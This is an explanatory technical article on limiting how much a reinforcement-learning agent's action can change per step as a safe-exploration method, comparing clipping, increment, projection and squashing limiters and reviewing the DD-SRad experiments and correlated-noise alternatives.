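# Limits on action changes as a method of safe exploration in reinforcement learning

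## Why limit how much a learning agent's action can change?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. When the program controls a physical machine, some of those trials break things. Safe exploration is the study of how such a program can gather the experience it needs without doing serious damage. One of the simplest safeguards is a limit on how much each action can differ from the one before it, which engineers call a rate limit.

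### The learning loop

For example, a controller might learn to set the speed of a server room's cooling fan every 30 seconds. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a similar data-centre system that learned to set fan speeds and water valves. The controller is the agent, and the room, the servers and the fan make up its environment. Before each decision, the agent receives the state, which describes the current situation: the temperature, how fast it is rising, and the load on the servers. The action is a fan speed, given as a percentage of full speed. The reward is a number that scores the step, perhaps minus the electricity used and minus a penalty for every degree above 25 °C. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. Control engineers call the environment the "plant" and the agent the "controller", and they use costs in place of rewards, as the overview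 *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

The agent tries to maximize the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, the agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 steps, which is ten minutes for the fan. A penalty that arrives an hour (120 steps) later counts in the agent's sum of rewards at only about 0.2 percent of its size, which matters when damage is slow to appear.

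Many algorithms also train a critic, a function Q(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes how an actor picks the fan speed, the critic estimates the value of that choice, and the actor improves using the error in the estimate. This error is the difference between the critic's prediction and the sum of the reward received and the critic's prediction for the next state.

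The usual mathematical model of this setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state, and a reward function. It assumes the Markov property, which means that the present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, and earlier history adds no information. Whether the property holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the fan controller received only the temperature, it would need earlier readings to distinguish a room at 25 °C and warming from one at 25 °C and cooling. Adding the rate of change to the state removes this particular problem.

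### Fresh noise at every step

An agent that always took the action it currently rates highest would never find out whether 40 percent fan speed does as well as 60. It has to explore, that is, to try actions other than its present favourite. Where actions are continuous quantities, the common way is to add random noise:

$$a_t = \mu(s_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

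Here μ(s_t) is the policy's preferred action and ε_t is a fresh draw from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, called this method the de facto standard in deep reinforcement learning, the branch that uses neural networks. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, still treat independent ("white") noise as the default of soft actor-critic, an algorithm widely used for robots.

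Because each draw ignores the one before, successive actions jump. Subtracting one step from the next gives

$$a_t - a_{t-1} = [\mu(s_t) - \mu(s_{t-1})] + (\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-1})$$

and the noise term on the right has a standard deviation of √2 σ, larger than that of the noise itself. Suppose the policy holds steady at 60 percent and σ is 10 percentage points. The fan then changes speed by about 11 points on average every 30 seconds, and by more than 5 points in roughly 72 percent of steps.

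The policy term can jump as well, so switching off exploration noise after training does not guarantee smooth actions. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee et al., 2026) reports that trained policies still produced oscillating actions without the noise, and attributes this to unstable training and noisy sensors.

Raffin and colleagues list four objections that roboticists have raised to independent noise. The most visible problem is that the robot shakes because consecutive commands conflict.

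Abrupt changes in action can also wear out equipment. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of their own robot experiments, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) warn that jerky motion may damage gearboxes and actuators (the motors, valves or other parts that turn commands into movement). In fans, according to *SCaLE* (2026), rapid changes of speed degrade the variable-frequency drives that power the motors and cause acoustic fatigue, though the paper offers this as motivation for its mathematics rather than as a measurement.

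Independent perturbations also tend to cancel out. Most machines act as low-pass filters, which means that they follow slow changes in a command and smooth out fast ones. The average of n independent draws has a standard deviation of only σ/√n, so if the room's temperature in effect averages the fan speed over 20 steps, noise with a standard deviation of 10 points shrinks to about 2.2. After ten minutes of varying the fan speed, the agent has learned almost nothing about any speed other than 60 percent. López and Cruz show the effect on a simulated robot arm driven by noise alone for 50 steps. With white noise, the gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm. With "red" noise of the same overall size, whose successive values stay close together, it averaged 61.4 cm, while their measure of jerk in the commands fell from 2.35 to 0.12. They add that strongly correlated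 noise can drive a robot into the boundaries of its workspace.

The last objection is that variance grows with the number of steps. Over eight hours the fan controller makes 960 independent draws, and the learning algorithm has to work out which of them helped. Methods that estimate how to adjust the policy by summing one random term per step get a noisier estimate with each added step. *A framework for reinforcement learning with autocorrelated actions* (2020) makes the related point that finer time steps make the problem worse, because each action is a small experiment, and a very brief one has little effect on the outcome. A fan controller that decided every second would make 28,800 draws in the same eight hours.

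Shaking and wear are hardware concerns. The learning concerns, cancellation and variance, are easy to overstate. Raffin and colleagues acknowledge that independent noise is often very effective in simulation, and in López and Cruz's experiments no correlated noise produced a significantly better final policy than white noise.

### The limit and three rules that resemble it

An action-change limit requires

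$$|a_t - a_{t-1}| \le \delta$$

at every step, separately for each dimension of the action. A controller with a fan and a water valve would have one δ for each. Both actions in the formula are executed actions, meaning what actually reaches the machine, as opposed to proposed actions, which are what the policy outputs. With δ at 5 points and the fan running at 60 percent, the next setting lies between 55 and 65 whatever the policy proposes. It makes no difference whether the proposed jump came from noise or from the policy itself.

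Given enough steps, the agent can still bring the fan to any speed, because after k steps the speed can be anywhere within kδ of where it began. With a limit of five points every 30 seconds, the agent can take the fan from 60 percent to a standstill in 12 steps, or six minutes. The effect of δ also depends on the length of a step. A limit of five points per step allows a rate of 10 points a minute if steps last 30 seconds, but 300 points a minute if they last one second.

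A range limit instead keeps the action between a fixed minimum and maximum, such as a fan speed between 20 and 90 percent, regardless of the previous action. It allows the fan to jump from 20 to 90 percent in one step but prevents it from stopping, even gradually. Designers often combine a range limit with a limit on changes. Raffin and colleagues limited force changes on a tendon-driven robot to 5 newtons per step and kept the forces themselves between 10 and 40 newtons. They gave "safety reasons" for the range, not for the limit on changes. The data-centre exploration rule in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also combines a safe range with a maximum step.

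People also confuse the action-change limit with a limit on how far the policy moves in one training update. Trust region policy optimization limits updates by bounding the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the old policy and the new one. Ibarz and colleagues discuss it separately from their methods for smoothing actions. It compares two policies in the same state, while the action-change limit compares actions at two consecutive moments, usually under one policy. A policy that orders 90 percent above 25 °C and 20 percent below could go a month without an update and still change its action by 70 percentage points each time the temperature crossed 25 °C.

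The remaining lookalike is the gradual expansion of a set of states known to be safe. It too proceeds in small steps from a cautious start, but the steps are in the states of the system. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), a new state s joins the set if some already certified state s′ satisfies

$$l_t(s') - L\,\|s - s'\| \ge h$$

where l_t(s′) is a cautious lower estimate of the safety margin at s′, L is the fastest rate at which the margin can shrink with distance, and h is the margin the designer demands. If the tested state has a margin of at least 6 degrees, the margin can shrink by at most 2 degrees per unit of distance, and the designer demands 2 degrees, then every state within 2 units joins. The agent may move only within the set, and the paper proves that it then stays safe throughout with a probability chosen in advance, provided that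 the initial set really is safe and L is right. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) further requires that the agent be able to return safely from a new state to the current set. Neither test looks at the previous action. The fan may leap from 20 to 90 percent if the room stays within the certified states, and may not creep to a standstill if that would take the room outside them.

### Irreversible actions

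An action is irreversible if no available policy can then return the system to its earlier state or an equally good one. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026), a set of simulated tasks for robots that learn without a human to put things back, gives the example of a robot arm that pushes a block off the table to a spot on the floor beyond its reach. The definition allows for an equally good state because no physical machine returns exactly to where it was. A fan bearing, for example, wears a little in an hour of turning. Shaik and Venkataraman similarly require only a return to the range of situations from which the task normally starts.

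Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, use a stricter definition for planning problems with uncertain outcomes. They call an action irreversible if, in every state where the agent could take it, no policy makes it possible to return to that state from every outcome. They also argue that classifying actions only as reversible or irreversible is too coarse. In their example of a shopping agent, most actions cost 1 and returning a delivered item costs 10. Undoing an addition to the cart costs 1, while undoing an order that has shipped costs at least 12, and possibly much more, since the item may sell out while the agent tries to get it back into the cart. Much real harm can likewise be undone, but only at a high cost.

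Most guarantees for exploration require the environment to be ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other by some policy. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes this as assuming that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash. The paper also mentions a skier who takes care not to descend into a valley with no lift. The skier could reach such a valley without making a sharp turn, so limiting how much each action can change may not prevent this kind of mistake.

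### What the designer wants from the limit

Designers adopt limits on action changes for three reasons, and the reasons call for different values of δ.

One reason is to reduce wear. Wear accumulates, so an occasional large jump is tolerable if most changes are small, and a penalty during training may work as well as a strict rule. In *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) penalized jerky control in a model of a two-zone building's heating and ventilation and cut equipment switching by 60 percent. They expect this to extend equipment life and lower energy use, an inference from other work on such systems.

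Another reason is that the actuator may be physically unable to make large changes quickly. *A framework for reinforcement learning with autocorrelated actions* notes that electric motors often cannot carry out the constantly changing commands that white noise produces. If the fan motor can gain only 8 points in 30 seconds and the agent requests an increase of 30 points, the algorithm attributes the result to a speed that the fan never reached. In this case, the right δ comes from the motor's data sheet.

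The third reason is to avoid lasting harm, which a good average does not rule out. Shaik and Venkataraman show that if an agent is never reset and every step carries at least a probability p of entering an irreversible state, the chance of still being safe after t steps is at most (1 − p)^t, which shrinks towards zero. The fan controller takes about 1.05 million steps a year, so a risk of one in a million per step gives roughly a 65 percent chance of irreversible damage within the year.

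The goals overlap when the abrupt movement itself does the lasting damage, as when a sudden reversal strips a gear. They differ in the server room if the fan slows from 60 percent to a stop, five percentage points at a time, and the servers overheat until they fail. Every change stayed within the limit, spared the drive and was within the motor's ability. It is therefore unclear how much, if at all, a limit that serves the first two goals helps with the third.

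## How is each action forced to stay near the last one?

To enforce an action-change limit, the designer places a limiter between the policy network and the machine. At every step the limiter takes the network's output u and the previous executed action a_prev, and returns an action that stays within δ of a_prev and inside the range limit. In one dimension the two rules leave the interval

$$\left[\max(a_{\text{prev}}-\delta,\ a_{\min}),\ \min(a_{\text{prev}}+\delta,\ a_{\max})\right]$$

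If the first action was in range, this interval always contains a_prev, so at least one action is always allowed. An action with several dimensions has one interval per dimension, and together the intervals form a box (a rectangle in two dimensions).

Several constructions keep the action in this box, and they differ mostly in what they do to learning. In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor improves by following a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the critic's estimate rises as the network's output changes. For one dimension the chain rule gives

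$$\frac{dQ}{du} = \frac{dQ}{da}\cdot\frac{da}{du}$$

The first factor comes from the critic, and the second, the slope da/du, comes from the limiter. If da/du is zero, that step gives the actor no gradient, however large the first factor is.

### Clipping the proposed action

The simplest limiter clips the policy's proposal, moving any value outside the allowed interval to the nearest endpoint. If the fan runs at 60 percent, δ is 5 points and the policy proposes 90 percent, the limiter sets the fan to 65 percent. Clipping takes one line of code and works with any policy, including one trained without it.

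The limiter must compare each proposal with the previous executed action, not with the previous proposal. If it used the proposal of 90, it would allow anything between 85 and 95 at the next step, and the fan could jump from 65 to 85.

Clipping has a slope of 1 inside the allowed interval and 0 outside it. Proposed fan speeds of 70 and 90 are both clipped to 65, so the gradient doesn't show that 70 was closer to a useful value. If the designer treats the clip as part of the environment, so that the critic estimates the value of proposals, the critic's estimate is still flat between 70 and 90 because both have the same consequences. Exploration noise helps a little, because some draws land inside the interval by chance. A tighter limit makes the problem worse, since more proposals fall outside the interval.

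A common remedy is to add a training penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed action and the interval. The penalty pulls proposals back into the interval, where the slope is 1, while the clip still enforces the limit. A penalty without the clip gives only a soft limit. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) uses such a penalty and increases its weight after a change in the aircraft's controls exceeds a threshold.

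### Letting the policy choose the increment

The policy can instead output the change, which the limiter adds to the previous action:

$$a = a_{\text{prev}} + \delta\,\tanh(u)$$

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the change is always smaller than δ. An output of zero repeats the previous action. The network needs a_prev as an input to choose good actions, so a_prev becomes part of the state.

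The slope of this mapping is δ/cosh²(u), which never reaches zero but falls quickly, from δ at u = 0 to 42 percent of δ at u = 1 and about 1 percent at u = 3.

The designer still has to handle the range limit separately. If the fan runs at 88 percent and the range ends at 90, an increment of 4.8 points would take it to 92.8. The designer can clip the result at 90, but clipping again makes the slope zero there.

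De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen offer a way around this in *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They rescale the network's output, a number between −1 and 1, to bounds that may differ from state to state. With the fan at 88, the allowed interval runs from 83 to 90. A linear rescaling maps an output of zero to the midpoint, 86.5, so it would slow the fan by 1.5 points instead of leaving it unchanged. Their piecewise-linear version scales the two sides separately around an anchor point. If the designer anchors it at the previous action, an output of zero holds the fan at 88, an output of 1 raises it by 2 points, and an output of −1 lowers it by 5. The drawback is a kink at zero, where the slope jumps from 5 to 2. De Cooman and colleagues kept the anchor fixed and listed bounds on the derivatives of actions as future work.

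In tests on a simulated highway driver, the bounded policies never crashed during training, while unbounded policies kept crashing even after long training. The bounds were based on where the surrounding cars were and what they might do in a reasonable worst case, which is far more information than a cap on the change in the steering command contains.

### Projecting onto the allowed set

Projection replaces the proposal with the nearest allowed action:

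$$a = \arg\min_{x \in A} \|x - a_{\text{proposed}}\|^2$$

Here A is the allowed set. When linear inequalities describe A, this is a quadratic program, a standard problem that a solver can handle at every step, though solving it takes some time.

An action-change limit on its own doesn't require a quadratic program solver. The squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension, and each dimension has its own interval, so clipping each dimension gives the nearest allowed point. A solver becomes useful when a constraint links dimensions. Suppose the fan is at 60, a coolant pump is at 50, each may change by up to 5 points, and a shared power budget caps their sum at 115. If the policy proposes 75 and 65, clipping gives 65 and 55, which add up to 120 and exceed the budget. The quadratic program returns 62.5 and 52.5, the nearest pair that satisfies all the limits.

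Designers can make the solver the last layer of the network and differentiate through it. In the example, a proposal to shift some power from the pump to the fan passes through in full, while a proposal to raise both has no effect. In a corner of the box, the whole gradient is zero. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) call this the zero-gradient issue in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*.

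One benchmark study compared 13 algorithms on simulated robots, with ten training runs for each combination of algorithm and constraint. The constraints included caps on total mechanical power and on the sum of squared torques, but none of them involved the previous action. Differentiating through the solver took much longer to run and did not perform significantly better than the simpler approach of projecting actions outside the network and penalizing proposed actions that violate the constraints.

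α-projection, one of the less computationally demanding alternatives, pulls a forbidden action towards a chosen point inside the allowed set until the action is allowed. Forbidden actions that lie in different directions from that point become different allowed actions, so the method preserves part of the gradient.

### Squashing the output smoothly

Kasaura and colleagues also proposed radial squashing, which compresses every output instead of moving only the forbidden ones. It draws a ray from a centre c through the network's output u, finds the point b where the ray leaves the allowed set, and executes

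$$a = c + \tanh\!\left(\frac{\|u-c\|}{\|b-c\|}\right)(b-c)$$

An output far from the centre lands just short of b. Because b depends on the direction, the mapping can reach every interior point of a box, including points near the corners. Kasaura and colleagues note that the gradient never vanishes in any direction, although it becomes tiny along the ray when the output is large. Combined with soft actor-critic (SAC), radial squashing was among the best methods under several constraints. But under one constraint on a two-joint arm, it averaged −2.3, against 18.2 for plain projection. The researchers left the reason for later research.

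Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, designed a version specifically for action-change limits. Their method, DD-SRad, treats each joint i of a robot separately:

$$a^i = a^i_{\text{prev}} + R^i_{\text{eff}}\,\frac{u^i}{\sqrt{1+(u^i)^2}}$$

The effective radius R_eff is the smaller of the joint's limit δ and the distance from the previous action to the range limit in the direction of travel. That distance is a_max − a_prev if u is positive and a_prev − a_min if u is negative.

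The fraction always lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the action changes by no more than R_eff. R_eff is at most δ and at most the remaining room, so the new action meets both the action-change limit and the range limit. Because the new action is in range, the same argument applies at the next step. The argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so both limits hold from the first exploratory step of an untrained policy, as they also do with correct clipping.

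For example, two joints have limits of 0.2 and 0.5, a range from −1 to 1, a previous action of (0.9, 0) and a network output of (2, −1). Joint 1's output is positive, and the joint has only 0.1 of room to rise, so its radius is 0.1. The fraction is 2/√5 ≈ 0.894, and the joint moves to 0.9 + 0.089 = 0.989. Joint 2's output is negative, and the joint has 1 unit of room to fall, so its radius is its limit, 0.5. The fraction is −1/√2 ≈ −0.707, and the joint moves to −0.354.

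The table below compares the methods using these numbers. In clipping, the output is a proposed action, while in the other methods it is a step from the previous action. Each slope is the change in a joint's executed action per unit change in the output for that joint.

| Construction | Executed action | Slope, joint 1 | Slope, joint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, or projection onto the box | (1.000, −0.500) | 0 | 0 |
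| tanh increment, then a range clip | (1.000, −0.381) | 0 | 0.210 |
| Radial squashing centred on the previous action | (1.000, −0.050) | about 0 | 0.050 |
| DD-SRad | (0.989, −0.354) | 0.009 | 0.177 |

Radial squashing preserves the direction of the output, so joint 1's lack of room also limits how far joint 2 can move. The policy could reach the action that DD-SRad gives, but only if its output had a different direction.

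The slope of DD-SRad is R_eff/(1 + u²)^(3/2), which shrinks more slowly than the slope of tanh as the output u moves away from 0. At u = 5 it is about 40 times larger for the same radius. It can still become very small. If the previous action was 0.999 and u is 2, the slope is about 0.0001, so even a strong gradient from the critic towards lower actions will change the output only slowly. Liao and colleagues add a penalty on u² to keep outputs moderate, so their method, like clipping, relies on a training penalty to keep the gradient usable. When they varied the weight of this penalty on one task with tight limits, the smallest weight gave the worst return.

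They also claim that the slopes of different joints never differ by more than the ratio of the loosest limit to the tightest, which is 2.5 in the example. This is wrong, because away from the range limits the same output of (2, −1) gives slopes of 0.018 and 0.177, a ratio of about 10. The proof that both limits hold does not use the claim, but the argument that gradients stay well balanced across joints does.

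### A ball in place of a box

The main geometric argument for DD-SRad is that earlier squashing methods waste most of the box. Liao and colleagues describe the method of Kasaura and colleagues with a formula in which all joints share one radius:

$$a = c + R\,\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+\|u\|^2}}$$

The reachable actions then form a ball of radius R around the centre. To respect every joint's limit, R must be no larger than the smallest limit. In the two-joint example R is 0.2, and the output (2, −1) moves joint 2 by only 0.082. It would also take joint 1 to 1.063, past the end of its range, so this method needs a further clip.

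For d joints, away from the range limits, the ratio of the two volumes is

$$\frac{V_{\text{box}}}{V_{\text{ball}}} = \left[\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)^{d}\Gamma\!\left(1+\frac{d}{2}\right)\right]\times\prod_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_i}{\delta_{\text{smallest}}}$$

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(5) = 4! = 24. Take eight joints, four with a limit of 0.2 and four with a limit of 0.5. The factor in square brackets is about 63 and the product after it is (0.5/0.2)⁴ ≈ 39, so the box has about 2,460 times the volume of the ball.

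The factor of 63 would remain even if all the limits were equal, because the ball excludes the corners of the box. If all eight joints move by the same amount at once, the ball allows each joint 0.2/√8 ≈ 0.07 per step, compared with 0.2 for the box.

However, volume exaggerates the practical loss. A fast joint that moves alone can still move 0.2 instead of 0.5, or 40 percent of its reach. For the 17-joint robot in the experiments below, the formula gives a ratio of roughly 900 billion, yet with SAC the ball method achieved about half the return of DD-SRad.

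A more serious objection is that the method Kasaura and colleagues published does not use the ball. Their mapping stretches to the true boundary in every direction and can fill the box, so the ratio of 2,460 measures the loss from a variant that Liao and colleagues built themselves. The abstract of the DD-SRad study also attributes ball-shaped constraints to projection by quadratic program, but projection onto the box is clipping, and according to the study's settings, its clipping baselines, including the one labeled "QP", clip each joint separately. The baselines that already use the whole box are therefore the real test of the new method.

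### Drawing only allowed actions

Two other recent lines of work restrict the random draw itself. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, cut off the parts of the policy's bell curve that lie outside the allowed set and scale up the rest so that its total probability is 1. For an interval from l to h, the new density is

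$$\pi^s(a) = \frac{\pi(a)}{F(h)-F(l)}$$

where F(x) is the original probability of a draw below x. To sample from it, the program draws a number y uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns the action at which F equals F(l) + y(F(h) − F(l)). Every draw falls inside the interval.

Joint 1 in the example may go anywhere between 0.7 and 1.0. Suppose the policy's bell curve has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. About 15 percent of the curve lies in the interval, so the density of executed actions there is 6.6 times the original density. The gradient is weaker but still not zero, since raising the mean by 0.01 raises the average executed action by about 0.0013.

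The scaling matters because the algorithm uses these probabilities in its updates. On three simulated tasks, with ten runs per algorithm, Stolz and colleagues found that policies restricted to intervals mostly failed to learn when the updates used the original density, but learned well with the exact formula. The formula is exact when the allowed set is a box and the policy draws each dimension independently, as happens with an action-change limit. Stolz and colleagues calculated their allowed sets to avoid obstacles or keep a small drone stable, without using the previous action.

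*Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) describes an algorithm that draws actions from the unrestricted policy until it gets an allowed one, so forbidden actions never reach the machine. The algorithm records each rejected action as a step that leaves the state unchanged and incurs a penalty, which gradually moves the policy towards allowed actions.

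An untrained policy may need many draws to find an allowed action. If it proposes actions uniformly between −1 and 1, and the eight-joint box lies well inside that range, one proposal in 10,000 falls in the box. Because the joints have separate intervals, a designer could redraw each joint on its own, which would take an average of five tries for a tight joint and two for a loose one. Joints cannot be redrawn separately when a constraint ties them together.

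Hung and colleagues report that, after training, 99 to 100 percent of proposed actions were allowed on two walking tasks but only 78 percent on a third, so they kept a projection step as a backup. On that third task, their method took 57 seconds to produce a million actions, compared with 254 seconds for SAC with projection. Rejection sampling is not guaranteed to finish within a set time. Stolz and colleagues solve this for convex sets by switching to a slower but reliable sampler after a fixed number of failures.

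In both papers, the allowed set can depend on the state, which can include the previous action. Liao and colleagues nevertheless list both approaches as unable to handle an allowed set that moves with the previous action. In an appendix, they concede that truncated distributions could be adapted by including the previous action in the state, and would then reach the same box. They did not run either method as a baseline.

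### The DD-SRad experiments

Liao and colleagues used four standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper (3 joints), HalfCheetah (6), Ant (8) and Humanoid (17). The robot earns reward mainly by moving forward. They trained with SAC and with TD3, an algorithm whose policy is deterministic apart from exploration noise, and repeated each run with five random seeds. An action in these tasks is a set of joint torques, so the limits capped changes in torque, but in their introduction Liao and colleagues argue from limits on how fast a joint can change position.

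The tight limits were 0.2 for some joints and 0.5 for others, except on Humanoid, where they were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over the five seeds. "Squashed by tanh" uses the same radius for each joint as DD-SRad but a different curve.

| Task and algorithm | Clip | Clip with penalty | Ball | Ball, then projection | Squashed by tanh | DD-SRad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
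| Ant, SAC | 1,517 ± 137 | 1,998 ± 125 | 1,448 ± 996 | 1,703 ± 232 | 2,719 ± 174 | 3,112 ± 788 |
| Ant, TD3 | 1,998 ± 282 | 2,917 ± 289 | 1,246 ± 376 | 2,147 ± 195 | 3,484 ± 781 | 4,260 ± 176 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 5,191 ± 346 | 5,204 ± 176 | 2,742 ± 1,350 | 4,558 ± 500 | 4,868 ± 267 | 5,620 ± 215 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 4,420 ± 117 | 5,291 ± 119 | 2,270 ± 1,126 | 3,810 ± 332 | 5,313 ± 341 | 5,498 ± 203 |
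| HalfCheetah, SAC | 1,798 ± 246 | 3,796 ± 59 | 1,432 ± 147 | 2,482 ± 433 | 4,205 ± 231 | 4,290 ± 682 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 1,484 ± 1,042 | 3,641 ± 681 | 1,518 ± 185 | 3,211 ± 128 | 4,000 ± 318 | 4,329 ± 529 |
| Hopper, SAC | 1,278 ± 165 | 2,319 ± 208 | 2,195 ± 735 | 1,624 ± 332 | 2,334 ± 276 | 2,610 ± 183 |
| Hopper, TD3 | 849 ± 251 | 3,256 ± 196 | 2,394 ± 322 | 1,020 ± 139 | 2,712 ± 228 | 3,312 ± 384 |

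DD-SRad has the highest mean in all eight rows, but its standard deviation range overlaps the runner-up's in every row except Humanoid with SAC. Overlap is only a rough guide. A Welch t-test on the printed figures, which compares two means with unequal spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.01 for that row and values above 0.05 for the others. One p-value below 0.05 among eight comparisons is weak evidence that DD-SRad performs better.

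DD-SRad also came first in all eight comparisons under wide limits, so it probably has a small real advantage in these experiments. Tuning may account for part of that advantage, because Liao and colleagues searched over the penalty weight for their own method and report no such search for the others.

The evidence for smooth squashing over clipping is strongest on Ant, where DD-SRad's return was 56 percent higher than that of clipping with a penalty under SAC and 46 percent higher under TD3. Squashing by tanh achieved much of that gain. On the other three tasks, clipping with a penalty reached 84 to 98 percent of DD-SRad's return. The penalty often mattered more than the choice between clipping and squashing. According to the study's settings, the two clipping methods differ only in the penalty, which raised the return from 1,798 to 3,796 on HalfCheetah with SAC and from 849 to 3,256 on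 Hopper with TD3.

To measure how much tight limits reduce returns, Liao and colleagues repeated the runs with wide ones. On every task except Humanoid, the wide limits let each joint's action change by up to 1.0 per step, half the full range. DD-SRad's returns were as follows.

| Task | SAC, wide | SAC, tight | TD3, wide | TD3, tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,925 | 4,290 (−28%) | 6,650 | 4,329 (−35%) |
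| Ant | 4,199 | 3,112 (−26%) | 5,088 | 4,260 (−16%) |
| Hopper | 2,764 | 2,610 (−6%) | 3,216 | 3,312 (+3%) |
| Humanoid | 5,384 | 5,620 (+4%) | 5,107 | 5,498 (+8%) |

HalfCheetah lost the most, which Liao and colleagues attribute to its need for large joint outputs. Their text puts the loss at about 40 percent under SAC, but their tables give 28 percent. The apparent gain on Humanoid comes from the "tight" setting being looser than the "wide" one for 12 of the 17 joints. The wide limit was 0.4 for every joint, while the tight setting allowed 0.8 for six joints and 0.5 for another six.

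The abstract also states that DD-SRad matches the unconstrained upper bound, but the tables include no unconstrained run. Discrepancies like these in a preprint are a reason to wait for independent replication before relying on its ranking of methods.

### Simulated humanoids

In the same study, Liao and colleagues also used two Unitree humanoid robots, again only in simulation. The H1, with 10 controlled joints, walked on rough ground, and the G1, with 13, walked on flat ground. Here the actions were joint positions. The researchers calculated each limit by multiplying the joint's maximum speed, from the manufacturer's specifications, by the 0.02-second step length and a safety factor. The H1's limits were 0.40 for the hips, 0.25 for the knees and 0.18 for the ankles. The G1's limits are less clear because the settings table gives 0.18 as the smallest, while the discussion of results gives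 0.10 for the hip-roll joints.

They tested each trained policy for 1,000 episodes. The two robots had different reward functions, so their returns are not comparable with each other.

| Method | H1 return | H1 falls | G1 return | G1 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 19.5 ± 2.4 | 88.0% | 4,954 ± 42 | 0.0% |
| Clip with penalty | 23.1 ± 1.9 | 70.2% | 5,213 ± 241 | 5.7% |
| Ball | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 100.0% | 1,312 ± 344 | 91.0% |
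| Ball, then projection | 13.6 ± 1.3 | 76.5% | 5,166 ± 98 | 0.3% |
| Squashed by tanh | 34.6 ± 3.0 | 58.7% | 5,145 ± 91 | 2.2% |
| DD-SRad | 37.1 ± 2.8 | 48.7% | 5,473 ± 238 | 0.3% |

On rough ground, the two smooth per-joint methods, DD-SRad and tanh, clearly outperformed clipping, and their spreads overlapped with each other. On flat ground, clipping was the only method with which the robot never fell, and it followed the commanded speed about as accurately as DD-SRad.

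Every method in the table respected the limits at every step, but the H1 still fell in almost half of its episodes under DD-SRad. Holding each command close to the last one did not prevent falls, which can do more damage to a real robot than a jerky joint. Liao and colleagues attribute the high fall rates to the terrain. Both robots fell most often under the ball method, which held every joint to the smallest limit. They may have been too slow to recover from a stumble, or they may have learned to walk badly, since the method's returns were also by far the lowest.

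## Does smoothing the agent's output do the same job?

Roboticists can also make successive actions more alike by correlating the exploration noise over time, filtering the agent's output, or penalizing jerky behaviour during training. Most of these methods reduce the average change between actions but don't limit the largest possible change. A filter does limit it if the filter's input stays within a fixed range, but it responds more slowly than a limiter with the same maximum step.

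### Correlated noise

The simplest correlated noise keeps part of its previous value:

$$\varepsilon_t = \rho\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sigma\,\xi_t$$

Here ξ_t is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between successive noise values. The square root keeps the standard deviation of the noise at σ for any ρ. This is a first-order autoregressive process. Its continuous-time version is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which gives exactly this formula when sampled at regular intervals.

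The change in the noise from one step to the next has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With independent noise (ρ = 0) this is 1.41σ, and with ρ = 0.9 it is 0.45σ. If the fan's policy holds steady at 60 percent and σ is 10 points, the fan's setting changes by more than 5 points on 72 percent of steps with independent noise and on 26 percent with ρ = 0.9.

But a bell curve has no upper limit, so large changes become rare but remain possible. At ρ = 0.9, the fan would still jump by more than 20 points about eight times a year. Raising ρ to 0.995 reduces even 5-point jumps to about one every 20 months, but the noise then takes about 200 steps, or 100 minutes, to lose most of its correlation with its earlier value. The agent would therefore try only a handful of distinct fan speeds over most of a working day.

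A designer could cap the change in the noise by drawing ξ_t from a bounded distribution. If the random term added at each step never exceeds b in size, the noise never changes by more than 2b per step. For uniform draws that give the same overall noise size of 10 points at ρ = 0.9, the cap is about 15 points. The cap doesn't limit changes in the policy's own output, so the policy that switches between 20 and 90 percent at 25 °C would still jump by 70 points.

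More elaborate noise processes use several past values and can make the changes themselves vary gradually. Raffin and colleagues mention one by Korenkevych and colleagues with two settings that control smoothness. They also note that such noise depends on its own history, which changes the learning problem.

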